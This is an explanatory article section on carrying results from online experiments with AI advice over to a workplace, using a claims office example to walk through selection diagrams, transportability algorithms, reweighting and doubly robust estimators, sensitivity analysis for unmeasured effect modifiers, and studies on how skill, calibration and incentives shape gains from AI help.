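The office's own records may still be enough. If nothing unmeasured affects both who uses the tool and who decides correctly, P*(y | do(x)) equals P*(y | x), and the office can ignore the experiment and compare its own claims with and without advice. Once an unmeasured common cause is present, this route closes as well. Imagine an office where half the claims are complex. Handlers open the tool on all of those and on none of the routine ones, and nobody records which claims are which. The office sees that 70% of decisions are correct with the tool and 70% without it. Two accounts of what would happen in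 the unobserved combinations fit those records equally well:

| Share correct | Observed? | Account A | Account B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Routine claims, no tool | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| Routine claims, with tool | No | 70% | 90% |
| Complex claims, no tool | No | 70% | 50% |
| Complex claims, with tool | Yes | 70% | 70% |
| Effect of giving the tool for every claim | No | 0 points | 20 points |

The experiment can't show which account is right, because an arrow from S to Y allows the office's success rates to differ from the study's in any way. A formula gives only one answer for each set of inputs, and these inputs are consistent with both an effect of 0 and an effect of 20, so no formula can calculate the office's effect from them.

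*A General Algorithm for Deciding Transportability of Experimental Results* (Bareinboim and Pearl, 2013) uses two small models to prove that some effects cannot be carried over from a study to a target setting. In both models, U is a hidden coin toss, people left to themselves choose X = U, and S is 0 in the study and 1 in the target. The outcome is Y = (X ⊕ U) ⊕ S in the first model and Y = S ∨ (X ⊕ U) in the second, where ⊕ gives 1 when exactly one of its inputs is 1 and ∨ gives 1 when at least one is. In the study, both rules reduce to X ⊕ U, so every possible experiment gives the same results in both models. In the target, both models always give Y = 1 as long as people choose for themselves. But if somebody sets X to 1 for everyone in the target, Y equals 1 half the time in the first model and always in the second.

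An office that hasn't installed the tool is in an even weaker position because it has no records of decisions made with advice. If there is an arrow from S to Y, it can't forecast the effect, even if no common cause is hidden.

Extra assumptions can allow part of the result to carry over. Pearl and Bareinboim describe their analysis as a worst case, in which any variable might modify the effect. If stricter auditing lowers the share of decisions counted as correct by 5 points both with and without AI, the difference between the two shares stays the same. An analyst can also settle for a range, like the earlier one of 4 to 12 points for an office with deadlines but no supervision. *On Transportability for Structural Causal Bandits* (2025) formalizes this idea by defining a probability as partially transportable when the inputs confine it to an interval narrower than 0 to 1.

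### What a missing S node means

Each formula depends on the S nodes that the analyst left out. Where no S points at a variable, the analyst is assuming that the same mechanism produces it in both settings. The staff-mix formula, for example, requires that no S points at Y. This means that a novice handler with AI advice on a claim would be right as often as a novice crowd worker with AI advice on a test case, and that the same would hold for experienced people and for people without advice. The adjustment isn't valid without this assumption, but many readers who would accept "we adjusted for experience" would hesitate to accept the assumption if it were spelled out. A sceptic should therefore spend the time on the missing nodes rather than the algebra, which is two lines long and undisputed.

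Adding an S node to every variable avoids false assumptions, but it also makes the experiment useless. If no mechanism is assumed to be the same in both settings, the office has to work out the effect from its own records alone. A forecast from a toy experiment therefore always depends on some assumption that a mechanism is shared, and the analyst has to find one that is believable.

### What the decision algorithm settles

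Small diagrams can be checked by eye, and for larger ones Bareinboim and Pearl provide an algorithm called sID. It splits the diagram into blocks of variables connected by dashed arcs. For each block, it checks whether its part of the answer can be computed from the target's own records or taken unchanged from the experiment. If every block passes, the algorithm combines the parts into one formula. Otherwise, it returns the part of the diagram that caused the failure.

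Bareinboim and Pearl proved that the algorithm is complete. Any formula it returns is correct, and when it fails, no other method could compute the effect from the same inputs and diagram, however large the samples. Their earlier procedure missed some effects that were transportable. If the algorithm fails on an office's diagram, researchers need another measurement or another assumption rather than a better statistical technique.

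The measurement may come from another experiment. Pearl's *The Do-Calculus Revisited* (2012) compares the usual practice of averaging unlike studies to averaging apples and oranges to learn about bananas. Pearl instead proposes drawing a selection diagram for each study and taking from each only the parts that the target shares. Combining these parts can sometimes determine an effect that no single study could.

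The completeness theorem doesn't guarantee that the diagram is correct, and it covers only settings that fit its framework. *Generalised Transportability via Causal Abstractions* (2026) lists the standard method's assumptions: the study and the target have the same variables, the same graph and the same meaning for the intervention. A toy experiment can violate all three. The claims office has supervisors and the web task had none, and "AI advice" may mean a label beside a picture in the web task but a paragraph inside the claims software in the office. The analyst can handle the missing supervisor by drawing the office's graph and marking the difference with an S node. If the advice itself differs, the two settings have different treatments, and an S node can't account for that unless the diagram also includes the features that distinguish them.

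### A diagram for the claims office

In the office's diagram, AI access has an arrow to reliance, and reliance has an arrow to the outcome. AI access also has an arrow directly to the outcome, because reading the advice may change how a handler thinks even when the handler rejects it. Five other variables affect how far handlers follow the advice, and probably how well they decide without it.

| Variable | Arrows to | Does S point at it? | What a toy study usually offers |
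|---|---|---|---|
| Experience | Case mix, reliance, outcome | Yes | Mostly novices |
| Case mix | Reliance, outcome | Yes | A set of cases that the researchers chose |
| Time pressure | Reliance, outcome | Yes | One time limit, or none |
| Accountability | Reliance, outcome | Yes | No supervisor and no consequences |
| Tool version | Reliance, outcome | Yes | One version |
| Reliance | Outcome | If habits differ for reasons not listed above | Measured but not randomised |
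| Outcome | None | If the audit and the answer key would disagree | Marked at once from a key |

The diagram has an arrow from experience to case mix because senior handlers often get the harder claims. An online experiment that assigns cases at random removes that arrow, so the office has to weight its results by combinations of experience and case type rather than by each separately.

Toy studies usually don't measure the effects of time pressure, accountability and tool version, because all three stay constant within the experiment. *Principles and Guidelines for Randomized Controlled Trials in AI Evaluation* treats the tool as a particular problem, because AI systems under study are often loosely specified or change rapidly. If a study describes its tool only as "an AI assistant", an office can't compare that tool with its own.

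Suppose S points at the five background variables but not at reliance or the outcome. Those five together are then S-admissible, so there is a formula for carrying the effect over to the office. But the formula requires experimental results for people with a supervisor and a deadline, and the experiment included no such people. Overlap therefore fails, and the office can't calculate the effect even though it is formally transportable.

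The office may be able to get round this problem by measuring reliance, which is how far handlers follow the AI's advice. If deadlines and supervision affected accuracy only through reliance, they would have no direct arrows to the outcome. Experience, case mix and reliance would then be S-admissible, provided that the office used the same version of the tool, and a small trial that measured reliance would supply the missing weights. The office can partly test this assumption with its existing records. Its handlers currently work without AI and have no advice to follow, so if the assumption holds, they should be right about as often as unaided participants with the same experience on the same kinds of case. If rushed handlers are right much less often, either deadlines affect accuracy directly or the settings differ in some other way, and the office would need a further assumption to use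 this method.

### The objection that nobody knows enough

The economist Angus Deaton and the philosopher Nancy Cartwright doubt that anyone usually knows enough to draw such a diagram. Cartwright summed up the general difficulty in 1989 as "No causes in, no causes out". People value randomised trials because these give an answer without a theory of what else affects the outcome. Deaton and Cartwright argue that this advantage disappears when someone applies the result in a new place, because the analyst then needs "a complete and correct specification of the causal structure".

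Pearl (2018), in *Challenging the Hegemony of Randomized Controlled Trials*, replies that the analyst needs a different and often easier kind of knowledge. Researchers may not know why people choose a treatment but still know much about how the study recruited its participants, since they partly controlled recruitment. Pearl also appeals to completeness, arguing that if the theory shows an assumption is necessary, critics can't dismiss the method because the assumption is too strong, since every other method must also make it or substitute something for it.

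Deaton and Cartwright (2018), in *Reflections on Randomized Control Trials*, recommend the method "albeit with caveats". They note that the analyst must know what is the same in the two settings as well as what differs, because every missing S node assumes that something is the same. The theorems identify which facts must hold, but Deaton and Cartwright ask what justifies believing them. They think this takes theory, observation and other kinds of evidence that no formal system can replace. They add that the graphs exclude causes that run both ways at once. Such causes may arise in an office, where heavy reliance on AI may lead supervisors to check more, and more checking may reduce reliance.

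They also warn that naming a social structure and treating it as one more variable does not show which of its details matter. In the office's diagram, "accountability" could mean a supervisor who reads every tenth file, a bonus for speed or the fear of a complaint. Some of these might increase reliance while others reduce it.

Pearl's argument about recruitment works well for experience, which an experimenter can measure and a personnel department can count. It is much weaker for accountability and time pressure, which differ because of the job rather than because of who signed up. For these, the objection still holds, and drawing the diagram doesn't supply the missing knowledge.

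A manager who skips the diagram and expects the same 8 points assumes either that no difference matters or that the differences cancel out. Either way, the assumption is stronger than any in the formulas. Pearl and Bareinboim concede that analysts may have only part of the knowledge they need, but defend the method as a way to find out what is missing and how much the conclusion depends on it. *From More to Better* (2026) argues that stating such assumptions matters more now that AI makes analyses easy to produce, including simulations in which synthetic respondents stand in for real users.

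For every S node it leaves out, the office can write down a reason that somebody can check, such as "Our handlers use the same version of the tool." If the only reason is something like "People are people", the variable should get its S node. If the S nodes rule out every formula for carrying the effect over, the diagram shows which mechanism the office would have to measure for itself.

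## Calculating the workplace effect and its margin of error

A selection diagram can show that an effect carries over, but the claims office still has to calculate it. In the simplest diagram, experience is the only effect modifier that differs between the experiment and the office. The office then needs the experiment's results for each level of experience and a count of its own staff at each level.

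### What the calculation assumes

Let X be 1 for people with AI advice and 0 for people without it, and let z stand for a person's measured characteristics, here just "novice" or "experienced". People with the same z form a stratum. Write τ(z) for the treatment effect in a stratum of the experiment and P(z) for that stratum's share of the participants. An asterisk again marks the office's values. *Causal inference methods for combining randomized trials and observational studies* (Colnet, Mayer and colleagues, 2020), a review of the statistical methods, lists stricter and looser versions of the assumptions. These are enough:

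| Assumption | In symbols | In the claims office |
|---|---|---|
| The experiment is valid | Y = Y(X), and {Y(0), Y(1)} ⊥ X among participants | Chance decided who got AI advice, and people's results reflect the condition they were in |
| The effect is the same within each stratum | τ(z) = τ*(z) | Advice helps a novice handler as much as a novice participant |
| Overlap | P(z) > 0 wherever P*(z) > 0 | The experiment included every kind of handler |

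The office can check overlap by looking at who took part in the experiment. It has not yet seen how its own handlers perform with advice, so it can't check whether the effect within each stratum is the same in the office as in the experiment.

That assumption allows office novices to be more accurate than novice participants to begin with, as long as advice improves their accuracy by the same amount. "The same amount" could mean the same number of percentage points or the same proportional cut in errors. Suppose advice cut novices' errors in the experiment from 42.5% of decisions to 32.5%, a cut of 10 points, or about 24%. If the office's novices make errors on 20% of claims without advice, a 10-point cut would halve their errors, while a 24% cut would remove only 4.7 points. The experiment doesn't show which of the two would carry over to the office. The calculations below assume that the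 cut in points does.

Nguyen, Ackerman and colleagues (2018), in *Sensitivity analyses for effect modifiers not observed in the target population*, add that both settings must measure the characteristics in the same way. If the experimenters counted years in any office job but the workplace counts only years in claims handling, "experienced" means different things in the two settings.

### From 8 points to 3

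In the experiment, novices gained 10 points and experienced participants gained nothing. Because 80% of participants were novices, the average gain was 8 points. It falls to 3 points for the office, where 30% of workers are novices.

Weighting the participants gives the same answer. Each participant's weight is their stratum's share of the office divided by its share of the experiment:

novices: 0.3 / 0.8 = 0.375; experienced: 0.7 / 0.2 = 3.5.

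Each novice now has a weight of 0.375 and each experienced participant a weight of 3.5, so the weighted effect is 0.8 × 0.375 × 10 + 0.2 × 3.5 × 0 = 3 points.

Unequal weights make the estimate less precise, because the forecast now depends mostly on the few experienced participants. If accuracy varies equally in both groups, dividing the number of participants by the average squared weight shows how many equally weighted people would give the same precision. For 200 participants, this is

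200 / (0.8 × 0.375² + 0.2 × 3.5²) = 200 / 2.5625 ≈ 78.

The loss matters for the decision. Suppose half of each group had AI advice and accuracy has a standard deviation of 15 points within each group. The experiment's result is then a gain of 8 points, with a 95% margin of error of about 4.2. The forecast for the office is a gain of 3 points with a margin of about 6.7, so it runs from −3.7 to 9.7. The data from these 200 people therefore can't rule out that advice would do harm in the office, even though it clearly helped in the experiment.

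Adding experienced participants reduces the margin of error much more than adding novices. Another 40 novices would reduce it from 6.7 to 6.6, whereas another 40 experienced people would reduce it to 4.8. Frattini and colleagues likewise advise software researchers that if a sample consists of students, a few senior engineers are more useful than many extra students.

### Handlers whom nobody studied

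Now suppose that the office has 30% novices, 50% experienced handlers and 20% specialists in, say, marine insurance, and that no such specialist took part in the experiment. Overlap fails, and weighting can't fix it because the experiment has no data on these specialists to weight. *From More to Better*, the paper on experiments and AI, gives an example from coding. An experiment on a coding agent might cover routine debugging, while users later adopt the agent for moving code to a new system. The paper points out that weighting can correct for a different mix of the tasks in the experiment, but can't recover effects for tasks that were missing, however much data the experiment collected.

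The office can still calculate a range. If managers judge that advice would change the specialists' accuracy by somewhere between −10 and +10 points, the effect for the whole staff lies between

The estimated workplace effect is 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × (−10) = 1 point if the third effect is −10 points, and 0.3 × 10 + 0.5 × 0 + 0.2 × 10 = 5 points if it is 10 points.

The width of this range depends on the specialists' share of the staff and on the managers' judgement. Without that judgement, the office knows only that accuracy must lie between 0% and 100%, so the range would run from −17 to 23. Existing records can sometimes narrow the range. If audits show that specialists already decide 95% of claims correctly, advice can add at most 5 points to their accuracy, and the upper end of the range falls from 5 to 4.

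The range of 1 to 5 also leaves out sampling error. Under the same assumptions, the margin of error on the part the experiment measured is about 4.9 points, so the full range is roughly −3.9 to 9.9. Ten times as many participants would cut that margin to about 1.5 points, but the specialists would still add 2 points at each end.

The other option is to forecast only for the 80% of staff who resemble somebody in the experiment. Their predicted gain is 3 / 0.8 = 3.75 points. The office could give the tool to those handlers first and make no prediction about the specialists.

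### Estimators for more than one characteristic

With one characteristic and two strata, the office can do the calculation by hand. But five bands of experience, six types of claim and four regions make 120 strata, so 200 participants would leave an average of fewer than two people in each. When strata are this small, analysts use statistical models of who took part, how people performed, or both.

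Inverse-probability weighting models who took part. The analyst puts the n participants and the N office staff into one file and fits a model, often a logistic regression, that predicts from z whether a record comes from the study or the office. The weight is

w(z) = (n / N) × P(office | z) / P(study | z).

For an office with 2,000 handlers, the file contains 160 novices from the study and 600 from the office, so each study novice gets a weight of (200 / 2,000) × (600 / 160) = 0.375, as before. The estimated effect is the weighted average outcome with AI minus the weighted average outcome without it.

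This estimator fails when the model of who took part is wrong, and it becomes unstable when some weights are extreme. If only two of the 200 participants had been experienced, one with advice and one without, each would have a weight of 70, and the difference between their scores would account for 70% of the forecast. Analysts can reduce this instability by grouping participants with similar weights, but grouping removes less of the bias than individual weights do. In a simulation by Colnet and colleagues, estimates that used fewer than ten groups were still biased.

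The outcome-regression estimator, also called the g-formula, models performance instead. The analyst uses the experiment to fit one model that predicts accuracy with AI from z, written g₁(z), and another that predicts it without AI, written g₀(z). Both models then make a prediction for every handler in the office, and the estimate is the average difference:

(1 / N) Σ [g₁(zⱼ) − g₀(zⱼ)].

Suppose novices in the experiment were right 67.5% of the time with advice and 57.5% without it, and experienced participants were right 70% of the time either way. The predicted accuracy for the office is 69.25% with advice and 66.25% without, a difference of 3 percentage points.

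The g-formula tends to give steadier estimates than weighting, but it fails when the performance models have the wrong shape. The risk is greatest where overlap is poor, because a regression produces a prediction for any handler, including kinds that nobody studied. If the gain from advice was 10 points for people with no experience and 6 points for people with two years, a straight line through those results predicts a loss of 10 points for a handler with ten years, even though nobody in the experiment did worse with advice.

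A doubly robust estimator combines the two. It starts from the g-formula's answer and corrects it with the weighted average of the model's errors on the participants. Suppose that an analyst forgot about experience and predicted a gain of 8 points for everybody. That prediction is 2 points too low for novices and 8 points too high for experienced people, so the correction is

0.8 × 0.375 × 2 + 0.2 × 3.5 × (−8) = −5 points,

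and the estimate is 8 − 5 = 3. Now suppose instead that the performance models are right and the weights are wrong. The errors average out to zero in each stratum, so the wrong weights have nothing to distort and the answer is again 3. In large samples, the estimator is correct as long as either model is.

Colnet and colleagues tested this with simulated data. Weighting was biased when they used the wrong model of participation, and the g-formula was biased when they used the wrong model of outcomes, but the doubly robust estimator was unbiased in both cases. When both models were wrong, the doubly robust estimator was also biased, and only estimators based on calibration weighting still worked. Calibration weighting works without a participation model. It weights participants as equally as possible while making their average characteristics match the target's.

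The choice of estimator can also affect the conclusion with real data. Colnet and colleagues used a trial of tranexamic acid, a drug that limits bleeding, in about 9,200 people with head injuries to estimate the drug's effect in 8,248 patients from a French trauma register. The trial had found no significant effect on deaths. For the French patients, half of the estimators also showed no significant effect, while some of the others suggested harm. Missing entries in the register may explain part of the difference. An office that runs only one estimator wouldn't discover that its answer depends on which one it chose.

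All of these estimators assume that the effect is the same within each stratum. A "doubly robust" estimator protects against a badly specified model, but not against an effect modifier that nobody measured.

### A simulation of AI-assisted code review

Frattini and colleagues compared several of these estimators in their code review simulation, which modeled 1,000 developers and a trial that recruited mostly the less experienced ones. The outcome was a score for how well a developer detects defects. They set the true average effect of AI help at 16.7 and made the effect shrink with experience, steeply at first and then more slowly. They repeated the simulation 50 times and applied four estimators to each dataset.

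| Estimator | How it uses experience | Estimates compared with the true 16.7 |
|---|---|---|
| Difference in means | Ignores it | Far too high |
| Linear regression with an interaction | Lets the effect change with experience along a straight line | Too high, but much closer |
| Inverse-probability weighting | Weights the trial to match the population | Centred near the true value, widely scattered |
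| G-formula | Predicts outcomes for the developers outside the trial | Centred near the true value, with less scatter |

Frattini and colleagues attribute the regression's error to its straight line. That may be only part of the reason, because their g-formula also used linear models, one for each half of the trial. Some of the g-formula's advantage probably came from averaging over the experience of the developers outside the trial, which the regression didn't use. They didn't test a doubly robust estimator.

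The researchers knew of no earlier use of these methods in software engineering, so the evidence that the methods improve predictions about AI-assisted programming comes from simulations of developers. The correction was also easier than it would be with real records, because the researchers knew every simulated developer's experience exactly.

### Effect modifiers that nobody measured

A real office can't be sure that experience is the only modifier that matters. Sensitivity analysis calculates how far the forecast would move if there were another one. Asiaee, Pal and Huling (2026), in *Omitted-Variable Sensitivity Analysis for Generalizing Randomized Trials*, show that the error is the product of two quantities:

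true effect − adjusted effect = β × Δ.

Here β is how much the unmeasured characteristic changes the treatment effect, and Δ is how much more common it is in the target than in the study among people with the same measured characteristics. The formula is exact if the treatment effect changes linearly with the characteristic, at the same rate in every stratum.

Suppose the characteristic is daily use of a chatbot at home, which neither the experimenters nor the office recorded. If advice helps daily users 6 points more than it helps others, and 70% of participants but only 40% of handlers are daily users, the error is 6 × (0.4 − 0.7) = −1.8 points. The office should then expect a gain of 1.2 points instead of 3. The error would be zero if daily use made no difference to the effect or were equally common in both groups.

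The office doesn't know β or Δ, but it can calculate how large they would have to be to change its decision. Their product would have to reach −3 to cancel the predicted gain. This would happen, for example, if the unmeasured characteristic added 10 points to the effect and were 30 percentage points rarer in the office. By comparison, experience changes the effect by 10 points and its distribution differs by 50 percentage points, so it moved the forecast by 5 points. An unmeasured characteristic would need three-fifths of that influence to cancel the gain.

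Asiaee and colleagues also offer a version without units, so that analysts can compare characteristics as different as age and motivation. It multiplies the share of the remaining variation in treatment effects that a characteristic explains by the share of the remaining variation in participation that it explains. The robustness value is the smallest product that would overturn the conclusion. In their illustration it is 0.04, and the strongest measured modifier, age, reaches 0.02, so an unmeasured modifier would have to be twice as strong as age on this measure to reverse the sign. That is reassuring only if the study measured something important, because an unmeasured modifier could easily be twice as strong as an irrelevant characteristic.

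The office can instead report a range by setting limits on β and Δ and widening its interval by their product at both ends. With limits of 6 points and 30 percentage points, the earlier interval of −3.7 to 9.7 becomes −5.5 to 11.5. The range is reliable only if the limits are high enough. In one simulation by Asiaee and colleagues, which left out the allowance for sampling error, the range never contained the true effect when the limit on β was too low, and always contained it once the limit reached β's true value.

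Huang (2022) derives a similar formula for weighted estimates in *Sensitivity Analysis in the Generalization of Experimental Results*, without assuming a straight-line relationship. The error in the estimate depends on how far the weights are from the correct ones, how strongly those mistakes correlate with individual treatment effects, and how much the treatment effects vary. Huang's example is a job-training programme with trials at 16 sites. The programme raised earnings by about $1,100 for women in Omaha. Weighting the Omaha participants to resemble women at the other 15 sites raised the estimate to $1,360. Nobody had measured motivation, but the weights included education and previous earnings, which probably correlate with motivation and so correct for part of the difference in it between sites.

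For this reason, Huang argues that adjusting for some modifiers is usually better than adjusting for none. But it can be worse when the errors from two modifiers cancel. If an unmeasured modifier raised the office's effect by 5 points, the true effect would be 8, which the unadjusted figure would match by luck, and the adjusted figure of 3 would be too low.

*Sensitivity Analysis when Generalizing Causal Effects from Multiple Studies* (2025), which extends Huang's method to several studies at once, warns that small imbalances can cause large errors when treatment effects vary a lot. Suppose that AI advice adds 30 points for people who check it and takes away 20 from people who don't. If the share of people who check differs by 10 percentage points between the experiment and the workplace, the forecast shifts by 10% of that 50-point gap, or 5 points, which is as much as the correction for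 experience.

The case is easier when the experimenters measured a modifier but the office has no data on it, because the experiment supplies β. *Causal effect on a target population* (2021) sorts the methods by where the data is missing, and it also requires an extra assumption when the study lacks the measurement but not in this case. Nguyen and colleagues recommend choosing a plausible range for the office's average and calculating the effect at both ends. If the experimenters had recorded daily chatbot use, and between 20% and 80% of the office's handlers might be daily users, the predicted gain would lie between 3 + 6 × (0.2 − 0.7) = 0 and 3 + 6 × (0.8 − 0.7) = 3.6 points. A one-question staff survey would replace the range with a number. Nguyen and colleagues also advise against dropping a possible modifier just because its influence isn't statistically significant, since most trials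 are too small to detect modifiers reliably.

### How much measured characteristics explain

Researchers can use repeated experiments to check whether adjusting for measured characteristics is enough. If differences in age, sex or education explain why an effect varies from place to place, adjusting for them should bring the results closer together. Jin, Guo and Rothenhäusler (2023), in *Diagnosing the role of observable distribution shift in scientific replications*, tested this on behavioural experiments paired with their replications.

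Their method divides the gap between two results into parts. Suppose an original study found an effect of 8 points and its replication found 3. The analyst weights the replication's participants to resemble the original ones, and the effect rises to 3.5, so background characteristics account for 0.5 of the 5-point gap. Also matching how people responded at an intermediate step, such as how often they adopted the advice, might raise the effect to 4.5 and account for another point. Chance and unmeasured differences account for the remaining 3.5 points.

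Jin and colleagues found little evidence that measured characteristics explained the real gaps. Some comparisons were too noisy to tell, but in others there was strong evidence that the researchers would have needed to account for further modifiers.

Jin, Egami and Rothenhäusler (2024), in *Beyond Reweighting*, examined the same problem on a larger scale, with 680 studies across 65 sites from two large replication projects. They used the data from some sites to predict results at others. Adjusting for measured characteristics alone produced intervals that were too narrow, so the true result fell outside them more often than it should have. On a standardised scale, the differences that remained after this adjustment were often no larger than the differences in measured characteristics. Sites that differed a lot in measured characteristics could therefore also differ a lot in unmeasured ones,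 and *Beyond Reweighting* uses this pattern to decide how much to widen the intervals.

The correction from 8 points to 3 still has some value despite these findings. The replication projects mostly recorded routine background details, which researchers had no particular reason to expect would change the effects. There is more reason to expect experience to matter, since the call-centre study also found that AI help benefited novices most. But the replicating laboratories were trying to repeat the same procedure, whereas moving from a web task to a claims office changes both the procedure and the people. The unexplained variation in effects is likely to be larger in that case, so the interval of −3.7 to 9.7, which allows only for experience and sampling error, is too narrow.

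The claims office can't use the wider intervals from *Beyond Reweighting*, because the method excludes cases where the way of recruiting people changes, and a crowd platform and an insurer recruit differently. The office has to set its own allowance through the sensitivity analysis. It should publish the limits it chose for β and Δ alongside the forecast, so that anyone who disagrees with them can redo the calculation.

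## Comparing the participants and their incentives

The claims office has to judge how much unmeasured differences between its handlers and the experiment's participants might change the forecast. In other studies, the effect of AI help has depended on people's skill, how well they judge their own ability, how much they are paid for a right answer, what they believe about the AI, and their goals.

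### Who takes part

Most experiments on reliance recruit people who don't do the job in question. Nearly all of the 22 studies that Raees and Papangelis reviewed used novices, and 45% set tasks unrelated to the participants' expertise. The samples averaged about 309 people. In seven studies, about a third, the researchers simulated the AI by supplying its recommendations themselves instead of running a working system.

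Samples also depend on who agrees to join. For example, some software developers refuse to work without AI, so they won't join a trial that might require them to. An office that gives a tool to everybody will include people like them, as well as people who would never have volunteered for a study of AI.

Many of these differences don't change the effect of AI help, but differences in skill often do.

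### Skill and experience

The call-centre study mentioned earlier, *Generative AI at Work* (Brynjolfsson, Li and Raymond, 2024), provides some of the best workplace evidence that the effect of AI assistance depends on the worker's skill. It followed 5,172 agents who answered technical questions by chat for a large business-software firm. An AI assistant suggested replies, which the agents could edit or ignore. The firm could train only a few agents at a time, so members of the same team got access in different months. The researchers compared how much each agent's output changed after getting access with how much output changed over the same months among agents who didn't yet have it. Managers chose who went first, which could have biased the comparison, but a small randomised pilot gave similar results.

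Access raised the number of problems agents resolved per hour by 0.30, or about 15%, from an average of 1.97. The gain was 36% among the least skilled fifth of agents. The most skilled fifth showed no significant change in output, and they resolved a slightly smaller share of their chats and received slightly lower satisfaction scores. Gains also shrank with experience, from about 0.7 more problems per hour for agents in their first month to none for those with more than a year in the job. The comparisons by skill and experience each held the other characteristic fixed, so years of service can only partly substitute for a measure of skill.

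The tool's training may explain the pattern. The vendor trained it on the firm's own chats and gave extra weight to those of top performers. Weaker agents therefore received something like their best colleagues' advice, while the best agents received something like their own. If this explanation is right, a claims office should expect a similar pattern from a tool that has learned from its best handlers, but has less reason to expect it from a general chatbot that knows little about insurance.

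A randomised trial at the Chinese e-commerce company Alibaba found a clearer loss among the top-rated agents (Ni, Wang and colleagues, 2026, *Generative AI in Action*). About half of the 5,940 customer-service agents in the trial received an AI assistant for four weeks. On average, access cut the time agents took to identify a customer's problem by 7.9% and raised customer ratings by 0.042 points on a five-point scale, but it did not change how often customers came back with the same problem within three days. Agents with low ratings before the trial improved most, while in the top fifth, ratings fell and more customers came back. When these top agents used the assistant, they spent longer in other chats before returning to a customer and replied more slowly. Ni and colleagues interpret this as the tool disrupting a routine that already worked.

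Every agent in the Alibaba trial had been in the job for less than a year. Sorting them only by experience would have classed them all as novices and hidden the loss among the best agents. The claims office's forecast of 3 points assumed experienced handlers would gain nothing from advice. If they lost 2 points instead, the forecast would fall to 1.6 points (0.3 × 10 + 0.7 × (−2)).

Skilled workers can also gain more from a tool than novices do. Brynjolfsson and colleagues point out that earlier computer technology mostly complemented skilled and educated workers, and Ni and colleagues cite two papers which warn that generative AI may do the same where it adds to expertise that people already have. Novices are likely to gain more when a tool supplies knowledge they lack, as a suggested reply does, while experts may gain more when users must know the subject to ask the right question or notice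 a subtle mistake. If an office's tool drafts coverage decisions that handlers must check, experienced handlers may gain more from it, even if novices gained more in the experiment.

### Knowing one's own ability

Two equally skilled people can use the same advice differently if one of them has a better idea of how often they are right. A person is calibrated when their confidence matches their accuracy, for instance when they are 75% sure on average and right 75% of the time. Caplin, Deming and colleagues (2024), in *The ABC's of Who Benefits from Working with AI*, measure calibration as

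C = −|average confidence − accuracy|,

so the best possible score is zero.

In one experiment, 732 people on Prolific looked at 160 photographs of faces and estimated the probability that each person was over 21. Randomly chosen participants also saw an AI system's estimate for half of the photographs. The AI was more accurate than about 94% of people working alone, and seeing its estimates raised people's accuracy by 6.9 percentage points, from 65.5%. But 68% of the people who saw the AI's estimates did worse than they would have done by copying them every time.

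The gain depended on both traits. If *a* is a participant's unaided accuracy and *c* their calibration, each in standard deviations above the average, the estimated gain in percentage points was

6.16 − 2.16*a* + 1.35*c*.

For people one standard deviation above or below the average on each trait, this gives:

| | Poorly calibrated | Well calibrated |
|---|---|---|
| Less accurate without AI | 7.0 points | 9.7 points |
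| More accurate without AI | 2.7 points | 5.4 points |

Overconfident participants lost most on photographs where the AI was right, because they overruled it, while underconfident participants lost most where it was wrong. Among people working alone, about 80% were overconfident, and the group's average confidence exceeded its average accuracy by 10.6 points. Participants received no feedback on their answers during the task, whereas claims handlers who see regular audit results may have learned how often they are right. If so, adjusting the forecast for skill alone would make it too low. For handlers one standard deviation more accurate than the participants, the predicted gain is 4.0 points, or 5.4 points if they are also one standard deviation better calibrated.

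Martin, one of Caplin's co-authors, later looked for the same pattern among professionals in *Revisiting the ABCs of Working with AI* (2026). The study used data on 227 radiologists who had assessed old chest X-rays with and without AI predictions. A reading counted as correct if it agreed with a panel of five experts. Both relationships had the same direction as in Caplin's study. Radiologists who were one standard deviation more accurate gained 0.69 points less from AI, and those who were one standard deviation better calibrated gained 0.49 points more. These are associations, and the one with calibration was not statistically significant in several alternative analyses.

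The size of the average gain did not transfer. AI raised the radiologists' accuracy from 90.1% to 90.6%, a gain of about half a point, compared with 6.9 points in the photograph task. Experts make fewer errors and so have less room to improve, but that explains only part of the gap, because AI also removed a smaller share of their errors. It removed about a twentieth of the radiologists' errors (0.52 of 9.91 points) and about a fifth of the errors in the photograph task (6.9 of 34.5). The tasks and the AI systems also differed, so the comparison can't show how much of the gap comes from the participants. Still, a forecaster could have got both modifiers right and overestimated the benefit several times over.

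### Pay and consequences

Crowd workers usually earn a flat fee, sometimes with a small bonus. *Incentive-Tuning* (Kaur, Salimzadeh and Gadiraju, 2026) reviewed 97 studies in which crowd workers made decisions with AI. Of these, 52 offered bonuses and eight did not mention incentives. One study paid $2.50 plus 5 cents for each correctly labelled review. Another paid $1, plus $5 to anyone who was right more than 65% of the time. Most researchers did not explain how they chose the amounts.

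Bonuses of a few cents give participants little reason to check what the AI recommends. If checking an answer raises the chance of being right by 8 percentage points, and a right answer earns a 5-cent bonus, the check is worth 0.08 × 5 = 0.4 cents on average. Someone who could earn $12 an hour elsewhere on the platform gives up a third of a cent every second, so the check is worthwhile financially only if it takes less than about 1.2 seconds. A participant may still check out of interest or conscientiousness. A bonus for reaching a threshold score gives even less reason to check to anyone who expects to pass the threshold comfortably or has no hope of reaching it.

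Researchers know little about how much incentives affect the results. Only 12 of the 97 studies discussed how their incentives might have affected their findings, and the few that varied the payments had mixed results. One found that rewards affected how often people followed wrong advice. Another found that the amount at stake made no difference to lay people's trust in a model, although it tested only a narrow range of stakes. Raees and Papangelis describe evidence that people are less likely to rely on AI uncritically when a mistake would have consequences for them, such as sending an unprofessional email to their boss, than when they are judging the sentiment of a tweet.

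Performance pressure may be a more important difference between study participants and workers than money. Haduong's doctoral thesis, *Improving Experimental Methods to Capture Real-World Human-AI Perceptions and Interactions* (2025), treats this pressure as a common feature of real work that laboratory studies remove. Its methods start from the observation that people behave more realistically when a task absorbs them and they want to do it well. Changing the task's setting, subject or rewards can increase that involvement, so experimenters may be able to restore some of the missing pressure without paying professional salaries.

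Stronger incentives at work don't always reward accuracy. Managers at the call-centre firm estimated that bonuses made up 20% to 40% of a typical agent's take-home pay, and agents earned them by meeting targets such as the number of chats per hour. A claims handler with a similar speed target might accept AI advice more readily than a crowd worker whose bonus depends on being right. Fear of blame could make handlers either more or less likely to follow the AI. Following it may give them an excuse when a decision turns out badly, unless supervisors hold them responsible for every decision they sign. The office therefore needs to know which mistakes get its staff into trouble, as well as how much it pays them.

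### When the AI is not real

Participants' behaviour also depends on what they believe about the system, and some researchers mislead them about it. Psychologists often accept deception if researchers explain it to participants afterwards, whereas experimental economists have a strong norm against it. In *The AI behind the curtain*, Collins (2026) argues that researchers commonly mislead participants in studies of human-AI interaction, which makes the results hard to trust.

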